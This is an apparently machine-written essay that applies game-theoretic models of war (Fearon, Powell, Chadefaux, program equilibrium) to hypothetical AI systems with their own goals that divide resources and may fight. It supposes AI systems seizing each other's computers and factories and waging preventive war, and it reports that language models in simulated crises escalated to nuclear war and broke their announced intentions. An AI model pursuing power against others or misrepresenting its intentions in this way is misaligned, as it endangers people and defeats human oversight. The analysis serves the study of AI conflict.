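# Whether self-binding code can prevent wars over shifting power between AI systems

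## Why rational parties fight, and what a commitment would change

In a hypothetical case, several AI systems with different goals have overcome a common opponent and must divide what they hold. One is growing faster than the rest. Whatever share it accepts today, it may later be strong enough to demand more, and the others can foresee this. Political scientists have studied situations with this structure among states for decades, and found that the slower-growing parties may attack while they still can, even if everyone is rational, well informed and would prefer peace.

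A commitment problem arises when a deal exists that would be better than war for all parties, but at least one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing will stop it from doing so. Some writers on AI think AI systems could escape this problem because a program, unlike a government, might be able to restrict its own later actions in code that others can read, rewrite its own goals, or merge with its rivals into a single successor. Whether any of this would help depends on what a commitment has to accomplish, which is easiest to see in a case with two parties and a single decision.

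### The puzzle of costly war

One of the two systems is the rising party, whose chance of winning a war will grow, and the other is the declining party, whose chance will shrink. For now, only today's odds matter. Suppose everything they hold is worth 1 in total. If they fight today, the rising party wins with probability 0.4 and the declining party with probability 0.6. Fighting destroys 0.2 of the value, and the winner takes the remaining 0.8. War is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the rising party and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the declining party. These are their outside options, meaning what each can expect from fighting instead of accepting a deal.

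The outside options add up to 0.80, while peace leaves 1 to share. Any split that gives the declining party between 0.48 and 0.68 is better than war for both. At 0.55, for instance, the rising party gets 0.45, more than the 0.32 it expects from war. The range of such deals is always as wide as the share war would destroy, here 0.2. If the rising party wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d*, the outside options are *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). They sum to 1 − *d*, which leaves a range of width *d* for any *p*.

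The argument in this form comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which illustrates it with two people dividing $100. They can each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31. Both sides in a war likewise know before it starts that fighting will bring losses a settlement would avoid. The inefficiency puzzle of war is why they sometimes fail to settle anyway.

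Two familiar explanations of war do not show why rational parties would fight when a deal would leave both better off. The first is that war can be worth the gamble. In the example, both parties expect to gain something from war, but both would gain more from a deal. The second is anarchy, the absence of any authority above the parties that could punish an attack. Anarchy explains why nobody prevents a war, but by itself it does not explain why the parties would choose war over a less destructive way to settle their dispute.

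The size of the required concession does not explain war either. Suppose the rising party starts with only 0.1. It would rather fight than accept that share, so the declining party has to concede another 0.22 to satisfy it. The declining party then keeps 0.68, more than the 0.48 it could expect from war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that, in general, if fighting is costly and both sides know the odds, the side making the offer prefers appeasement to war no matter how large the concession. Its opponent accepts an offer worth only as much as war, so the side making the offer keeps everything saved by not fighting.

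Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability that each side would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the disputed good as finely as they wish. It also treats each side as a single actor. Leaders who collect the gains of a war while others suffer the losses may start one for reasons the model leaves out, and an AI system made of parts with different interests might do the same.

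### Three explanations that reduce to two

Given that better deals exist, Fearon finds three ways in which rational parties might still miss them.

The parties may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the rising party believes it would win with probability 0.75, while the declining party puts its own chance at 0.6. They now expect 0.60 and 0.48 from war, which together exceed what there is to share, so no split satisfies both. Each gains from overstating its strength, so neither has reason to believe the other. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japanese leaders knew far better than the Russians how good their army was. If they had said so, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining convincingly how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Private information can cause wars even among parties that are able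 to bind themselves.

Rational parties may also fight because the disputed good is indivisible. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the immediate quarrel was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Fearon accepted this explanation as logically sound but doubted that it mattered much in practice, because parties can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he noted, have avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

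Powell takes the lottery further and concludes that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. War over an indivisible good is itself a lottery, but one that destroys some of the good's value. If the parties in the running example drew lots for the whole good, with a 0.4 chance for the rising party and 0.6 for the declining one, their expected shares would be 0.40 and 0.60, compared with 0.32 and 0.48 from war. The same argument applies to any way of settling the dispute that wastes value, however complicated, because a lottery can give each side the same chances without the waste. It applies even to parties that enjoy gambling, since they can have the same gamble without the destruction.

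So a deal better than war exists here too, but whoever loses the lottery has a reason to fight. The loser holds nothing, while an attack would be worth 0.32 to the rising party or 0.48 to the declining party. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On this view, war between rational parties has two explanations, private information and commitment problems, and indivisible goods belong under the second.

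A commitment problem can arise with little malice or bad faith. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead man cannot punish a betrayal.

Large advantages from striking first put the two AI systems in the same position. Suppose the rising party wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks first, but only 0.25 if the other party does. A surprise attack is then worth 0.44 to the rising party and 0.60 to the declining party. These values add up to 1.04, so no split of 1 can give both parties as much as they would expect from attacking first. Some deals are still better for both than open war, since they cannot both strike first, but at least one party would gain by breaking any such deal.

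Fearon describes two further situations of this kind. In one, the parties bargain over a source of power, such as strategic territory, so each concession strengthens the party that receives it and lets it demand more. In the other, power shifts between the parties for reasons outside the bargain, as among the AI systems in the opening case. The declining party then attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, and it may do so even if it expects no attack.

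### Promises, credible promises and bindings

A promise states what a party will do, but it doesn't by itself change the party's incentives when the time comes to keep it. A promise is credible if the party will have reason to keep it, and some promises are credible without a contract or outside enforcement. For example, if the two systems split their holdings at 0.55 and 0.45, and surprise gives neither an advantage, both are better off keeping to the split than fighting over it.

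This holds only while the odds of winning stay the same. For the rising party, war is worth 0.8 times its chance of winning, so once that chance passes 0.5625, attacking is worth more than a share of 0.45. Its promise was credible when made but no longer is, even though nobody lied and nobody's goals changed.

A binding either removes the option of breaking a promise or makes breaking it worse than keeping it. A commitment is a promise with a binding strong enough to hold when a party would otherwise gain by breaking it. Good intentions and sincere announcements are not enough to make a promise a commitment. Intelligence is not obviously enough either, and the argument about AI systems starts from that doubt.

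### Whether rational agents would fight at all

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a June 2017 discussion on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, contains the plainest statement of the view that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. The opening post treats cooperation between AI systems and the safe modification of a single system as the same problem. In the comments, one participant objected that an agent can fake the source code it shows to others, and concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war. Another replied that war wastes resources and so happens only when the two sides disagree about the likely outcome. Sufficiently rational agents, this commenter argued, would agree on each side's chance of winning and divide the resources in proportion.

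A third participant, citing Fearon, objected that differing beliefs are only one of two mechanisms that lead to war, and that the reply had overlooked the other, the inability to commit. They were unsure whether superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring the power to commit. The defender of peace then proposed that two AI systems on the verge of war could fight it out in one per cent of the universe, or in a simulation, and precommit to accept the result everywhere else. This is Powell's lottery with a draw that more closely matches how the war would have gone. Both parties could learn from a perfect simulation who would have won, but that would not give the loser a reason to accept the result.

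One commenter compared the claim to saying that rational agents who can talk first never betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The claim's defender replied that the bar for "sufficiently rational" was high and that agents who cleared it should be able to precommit. But this reply makes the ability to precommit part of the definition of rationality. It is quite plausible that agents who can bind themselves need not fight over broken promises. That leaves open the central question of whether an AI system could bind itself, however well it reasons. Another commenter said that enforced property rights serve as precommitment in a market, and that where enforcement is imperfect, each side must assume in advance that the other will exploit the gap.

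Human wars also give some reason to doubt that agreement about the odds is enough to secure peace. Powell notes that of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Both sides usually know each other's capabilities and resolve fairly well after a few years, yet they keep fighting. He also argues that Britain grew more confident during 1939 about what kind of adversary it faced, and that war came as the uncertainty shrank. We can't predict from these cases how AI systems would behave, because human governments and rebels are neither single actors nor ideally rational.

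*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* has since used Fearon's two mechanisms to explain why human states, too, might fight before one of them develops superintelligence. It gives more weight to the commitment problem than to the other mechanism.

The sharpest reply to the 2017 view, as it applies to AI systems, came in a 2019 discussion of the post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging*. According to the post, AI systems that could combine their goals in one agent would not need laws to keep peace among themselves. A commenter again suggested that war happens only when the parties lack common knowledge of who would win. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, replied with an example involving two countries and a ten-sided die.

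Both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. If they could enforce agreements, they would avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over on nine of the ten faces. If they cannot, A attacks anyway when it loses the roll. Assuming B submits when it loses, agreeing to the die raises B's risk of conquest from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, even though B knew the odds perfectly.

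In the running example, suppose the two AI systems draw lots, with the rising party winning with probability 0.4 and B, the declining party, with probability 0.6. B would honour the result, but the rising party would not. B therefore gets nothing if it loses the draw and still has to fight for its prize if it wins. That fight is worth 0.48 to B, so the lottery is worth 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288, while attacking today is worth 0.48. If B is rational and foresees the breach, it will refuse the lottery and fight, although the two sides never disagreed about anything.

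Wei Dai also considers a deal without dice. B lets A take over with certainty, and A compensates B for giving up its one-in-ten chance. But once A is in control, it can seize everything B owns, including the compensation. The compensation is secure only if B keeps some means of defending it, or if A has bound itself beforehand in a way that still holds after A takes over.

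## How a shift in power leads to war, and how much binding would prevent it

An agreement can give each AI system a share that matches its current odds of winning a war and still leave the declining system with a reason to attack. That system weighs war against all the shares it expects over time, including those it will get after its bargaining position worsens. Powell worked out when those shares are together worth less than an immediate war. The same condition can be used to calculate how large a binding would have to be to keep the peace.

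### The most the rising party can offer

In the one-round model, the parties divided a single prize. In Powell's model, a new prize worth 1 arrives every round, as it might if the two systems shared the output of the same data centres and factories. They can agree on a split of the current round's output, but neither can bind itself to a split of later output. Either party may attack in any round. The winner then receives everything that arrives from then on, less the fraction *d* that the war destroys.

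Later output counts for less. The discount factor δ is what one unit of output in the next round is worth today. With δ = 0.95, a unit is worth 0.95 if it arrives next round and about 0.90 if it arrives the round after. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so the whole stream is worth *V* = 20 rounds of output. A discount factor below 1 can reflect impatience, or a chance in each round that the stream will end for some unrelated reason.

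As before, the rising party wins a war today with probability 0.4, and war destroys 0.2 of the value. The rising party's outside option is therefore 0.32 per round, or R₀ = 6.4 over the whole stream. The declining party's is 0.48 per round, or D₀ = 9.6. Both parties know that the rising party's chance of winning will increase next round and stay at that higher level. R₁ is the rising party's outside option from then on.

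To keep the declining party from attacking now, the rising party must offer it at least 9.6. It can give up the entire output of the current round, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of later output, but only up to a point. From next round on it can secure R₁ by fighting, so nobody has reason to believe a promise that it will accept less. The most it can credibly leave to the declining party later is *V* − R₁, which is worth δ(*V* − R₁) today. The declining party attacks if even the largest credible offer is too small:

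D₀ > 1 + δ(*V* − R₁)

Since 1 + δ*V* is just the whole stream *V* again, subtracting R₀ from both sides and rearranging gives the form in which Powell states the condition:

δR₁ − R₀ > *V* − (R₀ + D₀)

The left side is the shift in power, measured by how much the rising party's outside option grows from this round to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to share minus what the two parties could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4 rounds of output. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

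The rising party also loses from this. A deal worth 9.7 to the declining party would leave the rising party 10.3, more than the 6.4 it expects from a war today. It would willingly sign such a deal, but the declining party can't rely on its promise because the rising party will later be strong enough to break it.

The condition becomes simpler if the parties are so patient that δ is close to 1, because a single round's output then hardly matters against the rest of the stream. Let Δ be the rise in the rising party's chance of winning. For patient parties, war follows if

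Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

With *d* = 0.2, any rise of more than 0.25 leads to war. If war destroyed only 0.05 of the value, a rise of about 0.053 would be enough. If it destroyed half or more, no rise would be enough, since a probability cannot grow by more than 1. AI systems that could seize each other's computers and factories largely intact would therefore be more likely to fight over small shifts in power.

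### How large the binding must be

How much the declining party can expect after the shift depends on who proposes the splits. Suppose the declining party does. It will then offer the rising party just enough to prevent it from fighting, and will keep the rest. The figures that follow come from applying Powell's condition to the running example and are not his own.

Suppose the rising party's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.7. From the next round on, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round to it, so under peace the declining party keeps 0.44. In the current round the declining party can take everything, because the rising party would rather wait than fight at today's odds. All later rounds together are worth 0.95 × 20 = 19 today. Peace therefore gives the declining party 1 + 19 × 0.44 = 9.36, or a steady 0.468 per round. Fighting now gives it 9.6, or 0.48 per round, so it fights.

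The declining party would have kept the peace for a slightly larger share later. A share of about 0.453 in every later round would have made peace worth exactly 9.6 to it, but the rising party's outside option makes the rising party concede only 0.44. The difference, about 0.013 per round, is the shortfall, which the rising party must later give up beyond what its outside option would make it concede. Over all later rounds, the shortfall adds up to about 0.25 rounds of output, valued at the time the payments begin.

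If the rival's chance of winning goes to 0.95 instead, the declining party can keep only 0.24 per round after the shift. It still needs 0.453, because that figure depends on today's odds, not on how strong its rival becomes. The shortfall is about 0.21 per round, worth about 4.25 rounds of output.

| Rising party's later chance of winning | Share left to the declining party | Value of peace to it, per round | Value of war now, per round | Shortfall per round | Shortfall in rounds of output |
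|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.544 | 0.48 | none | none |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.468 | 0.48 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.392 | 0.48 | 0.093 | 1.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.278 | 0.48 | 0.213 | 4.25 |

A binding need only cover the shortfall, not everything the rising party does or even most of how the two share their output. When the rising party's chance of winning is 0.7, a guarantee of little more than one per cent of output would prevent a war that destroys twenty per cent, so a partial or imperfect binding might be enough. But past a chance of about 0.68, where the shortfall begins, every further 0.01 adds 0.008 to it. A party whose chance has grown to 0.95 can gain about a fifth of all later output by escaping its binding, so the binding has to guarantee the most when the party under it has the most to gain by breaking it.

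These numbers are also optimistic, because they assume that the declining party keeps proposing the splits after it has lost much of its strength. If the rising party proposes them instead, it will leave its rival only the rival's outside option. After a rise to 0.7, that is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per round instead of 0.44, and a binding would have to cover about 0.21 per round, as much as it did for a rise to 0.95. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyses a model of this kind, in which the rising party makes all the offers and keeps whatever peace saves. With the running example's numbers, even a rise from 0.4 to 0.44 would then lead to war. Binding the rising party to a bargaining procedure may therefore be almost as useful as binding it to a particular share.

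The rising party's difficulty is partly that it cannot hand over more than one round's output at once. Powell points out that anything that lets it commit more to its rival eases the problem, such as access to capital markets or help from third parties. For a rise to 0.7, an immediate extra payment worth 0.24 rounds of output would prevent the war without any binding. For a rise to 0.95, the payment would have to be worth about 4 rounds. The payment would also have to be something the rising party could not simply take back after it had grown.

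Slower growth helps for a similar reason. If the rising party's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.55 and then to 0.7, the declining party can take everything for two rounds instead of one. This raises its value of peace to about 0.495 per round, and it no longer attacks. If the chance rises to 0.95 in equal steps, spreading the rise over eight rounds prevents war, but seven rounds are too few, even though each step is then only about 0.08. A series of small shifts can thus cause a war that none of them would cause alone. This does not contradict Powell, who presents the condition as sufficient for war and does not claim that every such war must meet it.

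### When a concession or a surprise changes the odds

In these examples, power shifts regardless of what the parties agree to. In a 1996 working paper, Fearon modelled the case where concessions themselves shift power. Two states bargain over territory, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds. One might expect the state that has to make concessions to fight at the start, before its concessions add up.

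Fearon found that bargaining over a source of power does not lead to war, as long as small concessions cause only small changes in the odds of winning. The state making the demands asks each time for just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting. Suppose the two AI systems divide their computing power in this way, the rising party starts with 0.4 of it, and each party's chance of winning equals its share. With the discount factor and destruction of the running example, the other party gives up about 1.2 per cent of its remaining share every round. Its share falls from 0.6 to about 0.32 after 50 rounds and 0.17 after 100. It never gains by fighting, because it can always expect exactly as much from peace as from war.

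The result changes if a single concession causes a jump in the odds. Among states, such a concession might be a mountain pass or a river crossing. Among AI systems, it might be the only factory that makes a certain chip, or access to the computers on which a rival runs. Powell shows that how large the jump must be to cause war depends on who has the bargaining power. If the party that demands the concession also sets the terms, a jump of any size can make patient parties fight. If the party that has to concede makes the offers, the jump must exceed *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 in the running example, because that party keeps what peace saves, which helps offset its loss of strength.

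A first-strike advantage is also a shift in power. In the earlier example, a party that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which raises the rival's chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.55. Powell applies the same condition to this case. For patient parties, the gap of 0.3 multiplied by 0.8 is 0.24, which exceeds the 0.2 that war destroys, so the condition holds even though neither party is growing. Here, though, a binding must rule out a surprise attack in the coming round, because a guaranteed share of later output would not help a party that has already lost the war.

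Powell's article describes another commitment problem, which can arise without a shift in power. Deterring an attack takes resources, and a war might end the need for it. If two patient parties together have to spend more than 0.2 of their output every round on defence, and a war would destroy only 0.2, at least one of them prefers to fight. President Eisenhower considered such an argument in 1953. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war. To prevent war between AI systems in this position, a binding would have to be reliable enough for both to cut their defences.

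### Bargaining over growth itself

The shortfall exists only if the rising party actually rises. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising party would not offer to give up some of its future strength, if that strength is what makes its rival attack. Most earlier models let the parties bargain over territory or output but take their power as given. He considers this implausible, since states often negotiate about weapons, troop positions and other sources of power.

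Chadefaux's own model has two periods. Each offer divides both the territory and military resources, and the division of military resources determines each side's chance of winning in the next period. He proves that the parties in this model never fight in equilibrium, no matter how large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising party gives up military resources, so it is no longer strong enough to demand a larger share later. This change in its incentives makes its promise not to do so credible.

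In the running example, the rising party would have to hold its chance of winning at about 0.68 to prevent war. If that chance is due to reach 0.7, the party needs to give up only about 0.02. If it is due to reach 0.95, the party must give up about 0.27, nearly half of the expected rise.

Chadefaux finds such bargains in history. The Cuban missile crisis ended with an agreement about missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet position once operational. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He also cites the French prime minister's order of 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border, though war broke out within days.

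Under the theorem, a shift in power is not enough to explain a war. Something must also have kept the parties from bargaining over it. Chadefaux (2009), in *Negotiating Power*, names two obstacles: capabilities may be indivisible or intangible, and giving them up may put a party at a disadvantage with third parties. The later article adds domestic politics, cases in which one party values the future more than the other, and fungibility, meaning that the same resources may be useful in both peace and war. In the basic model, military resources have no other use, so a party that gives them up loses only military power.

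Several of these obstacles look serious for AI systems. Computing power that helps win a war can also produce the output the parties are sharing, so destroying it leaves them less to share. A system that limits its growth to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others, which matters in a coalition. And if one system grows faster because it has found better algorithms, it can share them but cannot easily give them up.

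The model also assumes that resources stay where the parties put them until the next period. That is reasonable for a chip factory that would take years to rebuild. It is less reasonable if the rising party could recover what it gave up within a round, and unreasonable if that party only agrees to grow more slowly, because that is another promise it may later have reason to break. Chadefaux's solution therefore works best where growth depends on physical things that can be transferred or destroyed. Where growth comes from a system's research on itself, the parties would need a binding on that research, which raises the same commitment problem again.

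Bargaining can also fail because a party wants to become stronger. Chadefaux finds that states fight wars to acquire resources for later bargaining in equilibrium only if the captured resources bring increasing returns in power. Whether computing power has this property is an open question. It would if, for example, a system with twice as much computing power could improve itself more than twice as fast and turn the improvement into military strength.

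### What power and a round mean for AI systems

Applying the condition to AI systems requires estimating each one's chance of winning a war, which no benchmark measures. Benchmarks compare how well models do on set tasks and leave out much of what would decide a war, such as who controls the hardware, who has access to whose systems and who has allies. The lead on a benchmark might change hands several times a year with no effect on who would win, and the scores might not reflect a new method of breaking into a rival's computers that changed the odds overnight.

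Each party also partly chooses how much power it has. Powell acknowledges that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, which may make it look doubtful as an account of real conflicts. A party that sees its rival gaining can move resources from consumption to arms and offset some of the change. AI systems might do this faster than states if the same computers can run factories one day and defences the next. But the rising party can do the same, and a sudden move of this kind could itself be the shift that the other side fears.

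A round is how long a division holds before someone can reopen it or attack. This may be months or years for governments, and could be much shorter for AI systems. Shorter rounds alone would not make war less likely. The likelihood of war depends on how much the rising party can hand over before it becomes strong, compared with everything at stake afterwards.

This comparison looks bad for systems with long-term goals. Suppose a shift from 0.4 to 0.7 takes a year, in a hundred small steps, and both systems care about the output of the next thousand years almost as much as about this year's. Anything the rising party could give up during that year is then negligible. The condition for patient parties applies to the whole rise of 0.3, and since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is more than 0.2, the declining party attacks. So patience can make cooperation harder when power is shifting, although we usually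 think of it as helping.

### Tests of the mechanism

Tingley tested that effect in a laboratory experiment, *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Paid participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and he varied how likely their interaction was to continue. A higher chance of continuing led to more wasteful outcomes. The running example shows the same pattern. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 0.496 per round to the declining party when its rival's chance of winning rises to 0.7, so it does not attack, but it would if the discount factor were above about 0.93. Because Tingley's experiment changes the parties' future strength, it tests the commitment problem directly, though only with people and modest stakes.

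The evidence for AI systems is more indirect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which they were free to ignore, and then simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Two of the seven scenarios are about a power transition, in which one state learns that it is a rising challenger and the other that it is a declining hegemon.

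Payne reports that arguments for acting before the balance shifted appeared in every power-transition game, and reads this as support for the theory. I would not put much weight on the 100 per cent figure, because the prompts supplied much of the story.

One model justified its attack by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. Also, under the rules Payne describes, forces weaken through combat but the rising state never grows stronger with time, so a declining hegemon would not have faced a more powerful rival by waiting. The games show that language models will produce the reasoning behind preventive war when told that power is shifting, but not whether a larger shift makes them more likely to fight.

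The simulation also gave the models no way to make a binding deal. They could still make concessions, but in 21 games no model chose any of the eight actions that involved one. The models also did not always do what they had announced. Claude did so in 84 per cent of cases at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than announced in 70 per cent. Gemini did what it had announced in only half of all cases. Payne's results also illustrate that greater capability does not always bring greater power. GPT-5.2 had the larger share of nuclear strength, yet lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With deadlines, it became much more willing to escalate and won six out of eight. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

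In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a much simpler game 320 times with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacks. All players do better if none of them attack than if they all do.

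In the basic game, two players did not know how long the game would last, and 65 per cent of games ended in war. Of these 52 wars, 51 began in the first period. With three players, the share of games ending in war was 81.3 per cent. With two players, it fell to 42.5 per cent when they could exchange public messages, and rose to 100 per cent when they knew that there would be exactly ten periods. The models differed greatly. Sonnet never started a war in the basic game, but always ended up in one when it knew the last period in advance.

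Nobody's strength changes in this game, and Chupilkin leaves shifting capabilities to later work. The game most resembles the gunslingers' problem, in which each side fears that the other will shoot first, so the length of the future has the opposite effect from the one in Tingley's experiment. Here an attack ends a series of peaceful periods, and an open-ended future gives the players more to lose by attacking. When power is shifting, the declining side expects most of the benefits of the later periods to go to its rival.

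Players fought fewer wars when they could send messages. This result bears most directly on commitment because the messages were not binding. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that a player who wanted to end the peace should announce the attack one round ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise. Either player could have agreed to this rule and still attacked without warning in the next period.

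## How self-binding code would work in theory

In the theory of program equilibrium, each player writes a program instead of choosing moves directly as the players in Chupilkin's game did. The programs can read each other's code, and their output determines what happens. The same code can then contain a condition such as "keep the peace if the other side does" and act on it.

### Programs that read each other

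The standard example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 1 each.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player hand a program to a shared computer instead. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that other programs can read and compare with their own. Both players can therefore submit this:

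```
if the other program's text is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The programs' texts match, so both players get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and have no reputation to lose.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games and to any number of players. The players settle on a joint plan and all submit the same program. If the programs' texts all match, each program carries out its owner's part of the plan. If one player's text differs, the other programs switch to the moves that hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. A plan is therefore stable if it gives each player at least that payoff. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

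The short program's weakness is that it compares texts exactly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. An extra space in one copy makes the two defect on each other. The same happens when two people write slightly different versions of the same idea, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance every program worth cooperating with. AI systems from different developers would almost never match, even if they were peaceful.

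### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would look at what the other program does and ignore how its author wrote it. Barasz and colleagues study one that they call FairBot:

```
search for a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot
if there is such a proof:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and what the other does depends on a proof about the first. Mutual defection seems as consistent with their code as mutual cooperation.

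Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Suppose a proof system can prove the conditional "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" for some statement S. By the theorem, the system can then prove S itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove it for every statement.

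For the two FairBots, let S be the statement that both of them cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. By their code, both cooperate, so S is true.
4. These steps rely only on what the code says, so the proof system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

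Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer a variant, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

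Real programs can't search forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. They show that two such programs still cooperate if *k* is large enough. Of the roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty they asked, about 95 per cent guessed that the programs would reach the limit without finding a proof and would defect.

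The same theorem implies that two programs, given enough room to search, will defect on each other if each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Each finds a correct proof of the other's defection, even though this design looks friendlier. Two AI systems about to open their code to each other are therefore safer if both wait for proof that the other will be peaceful than if both stay peaceful until they find proof of an attack.

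Finding a proof can also take a lot of computation. If a program tries every possible text in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could test a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but this only helps if a short proof exists. A system with tangled code might be one that would cooperate and still get no cooperation in return, because the other program cannot prove this within the limit.

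### Cooperation by simulation

Instead of proving what the other program will do, a program could run it and see. If both try this, neither ever finishes, since each has to run the other running it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one and copy its move
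```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. One program will usually run the other, which will usually run the first again. Each program in the chain has a 1 in 20 chance of cooperating without running the other, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran, so both players always cooperate.

If a player submits a program that always defects, the other program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the player gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld compares the cooperating program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into single-round programs in the same way. A proof-based FairBot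 and a simulating program also cooperate when they are paired.

The small chance ε of cooperating blindly is harmless in most games but could be serious in a war, where it might mean a 5 per cent chance of leaving an attack unanswered. Reducing ε to 0.001 makes this unlikely but lengthens the average chain to 1,000 programs, which is a lot of computing for one decision if each program is an entire AI system. Shifting power adds another difficulty, because the declining party has to know what its rival will do many rounds later, after the rival has grown. It would therefore have to simulate that future situation as well as the rival's program. A proof could in principle cover all later rounds at once.

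### What the commitment folk theorem guarantees

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) ask how much conditional commitments could achieve at best. Their players choose commitment devices, which might be programs, contracts or lawyers with known instructions. A device picks its owner's move based on the other player's device rather than the move that device makes, because basing moves on each other can lead to contradictions. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

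The devices are also voluntary. Each player can decline to commit and choose a move in the original game, and the other player's device cannot then react to that move. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every finite two-player game, there is a set of such devices that makes every reasonable outcome an equilibrium. An outcome is "reasonable" if some combination of moves, possibly chosen by lottery, produces it and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it.

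The fight-or-relinquish game illustrates the value of the lottery. Its two players get 2 each if both fight. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. A fair draw for the prize would give each player 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. With equal average payoffs, they can get at most 3.125 each.

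In Kalai and colleagues' scheme, each player's device contains a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to choose the winner. If either player picks its number at random, the draw is fair whatever the other picks. The losing device then gives way because its owner has already committed to the result. This works like Powell's lottery for indivisible goods, except that the loser cannot reopen the dispute.

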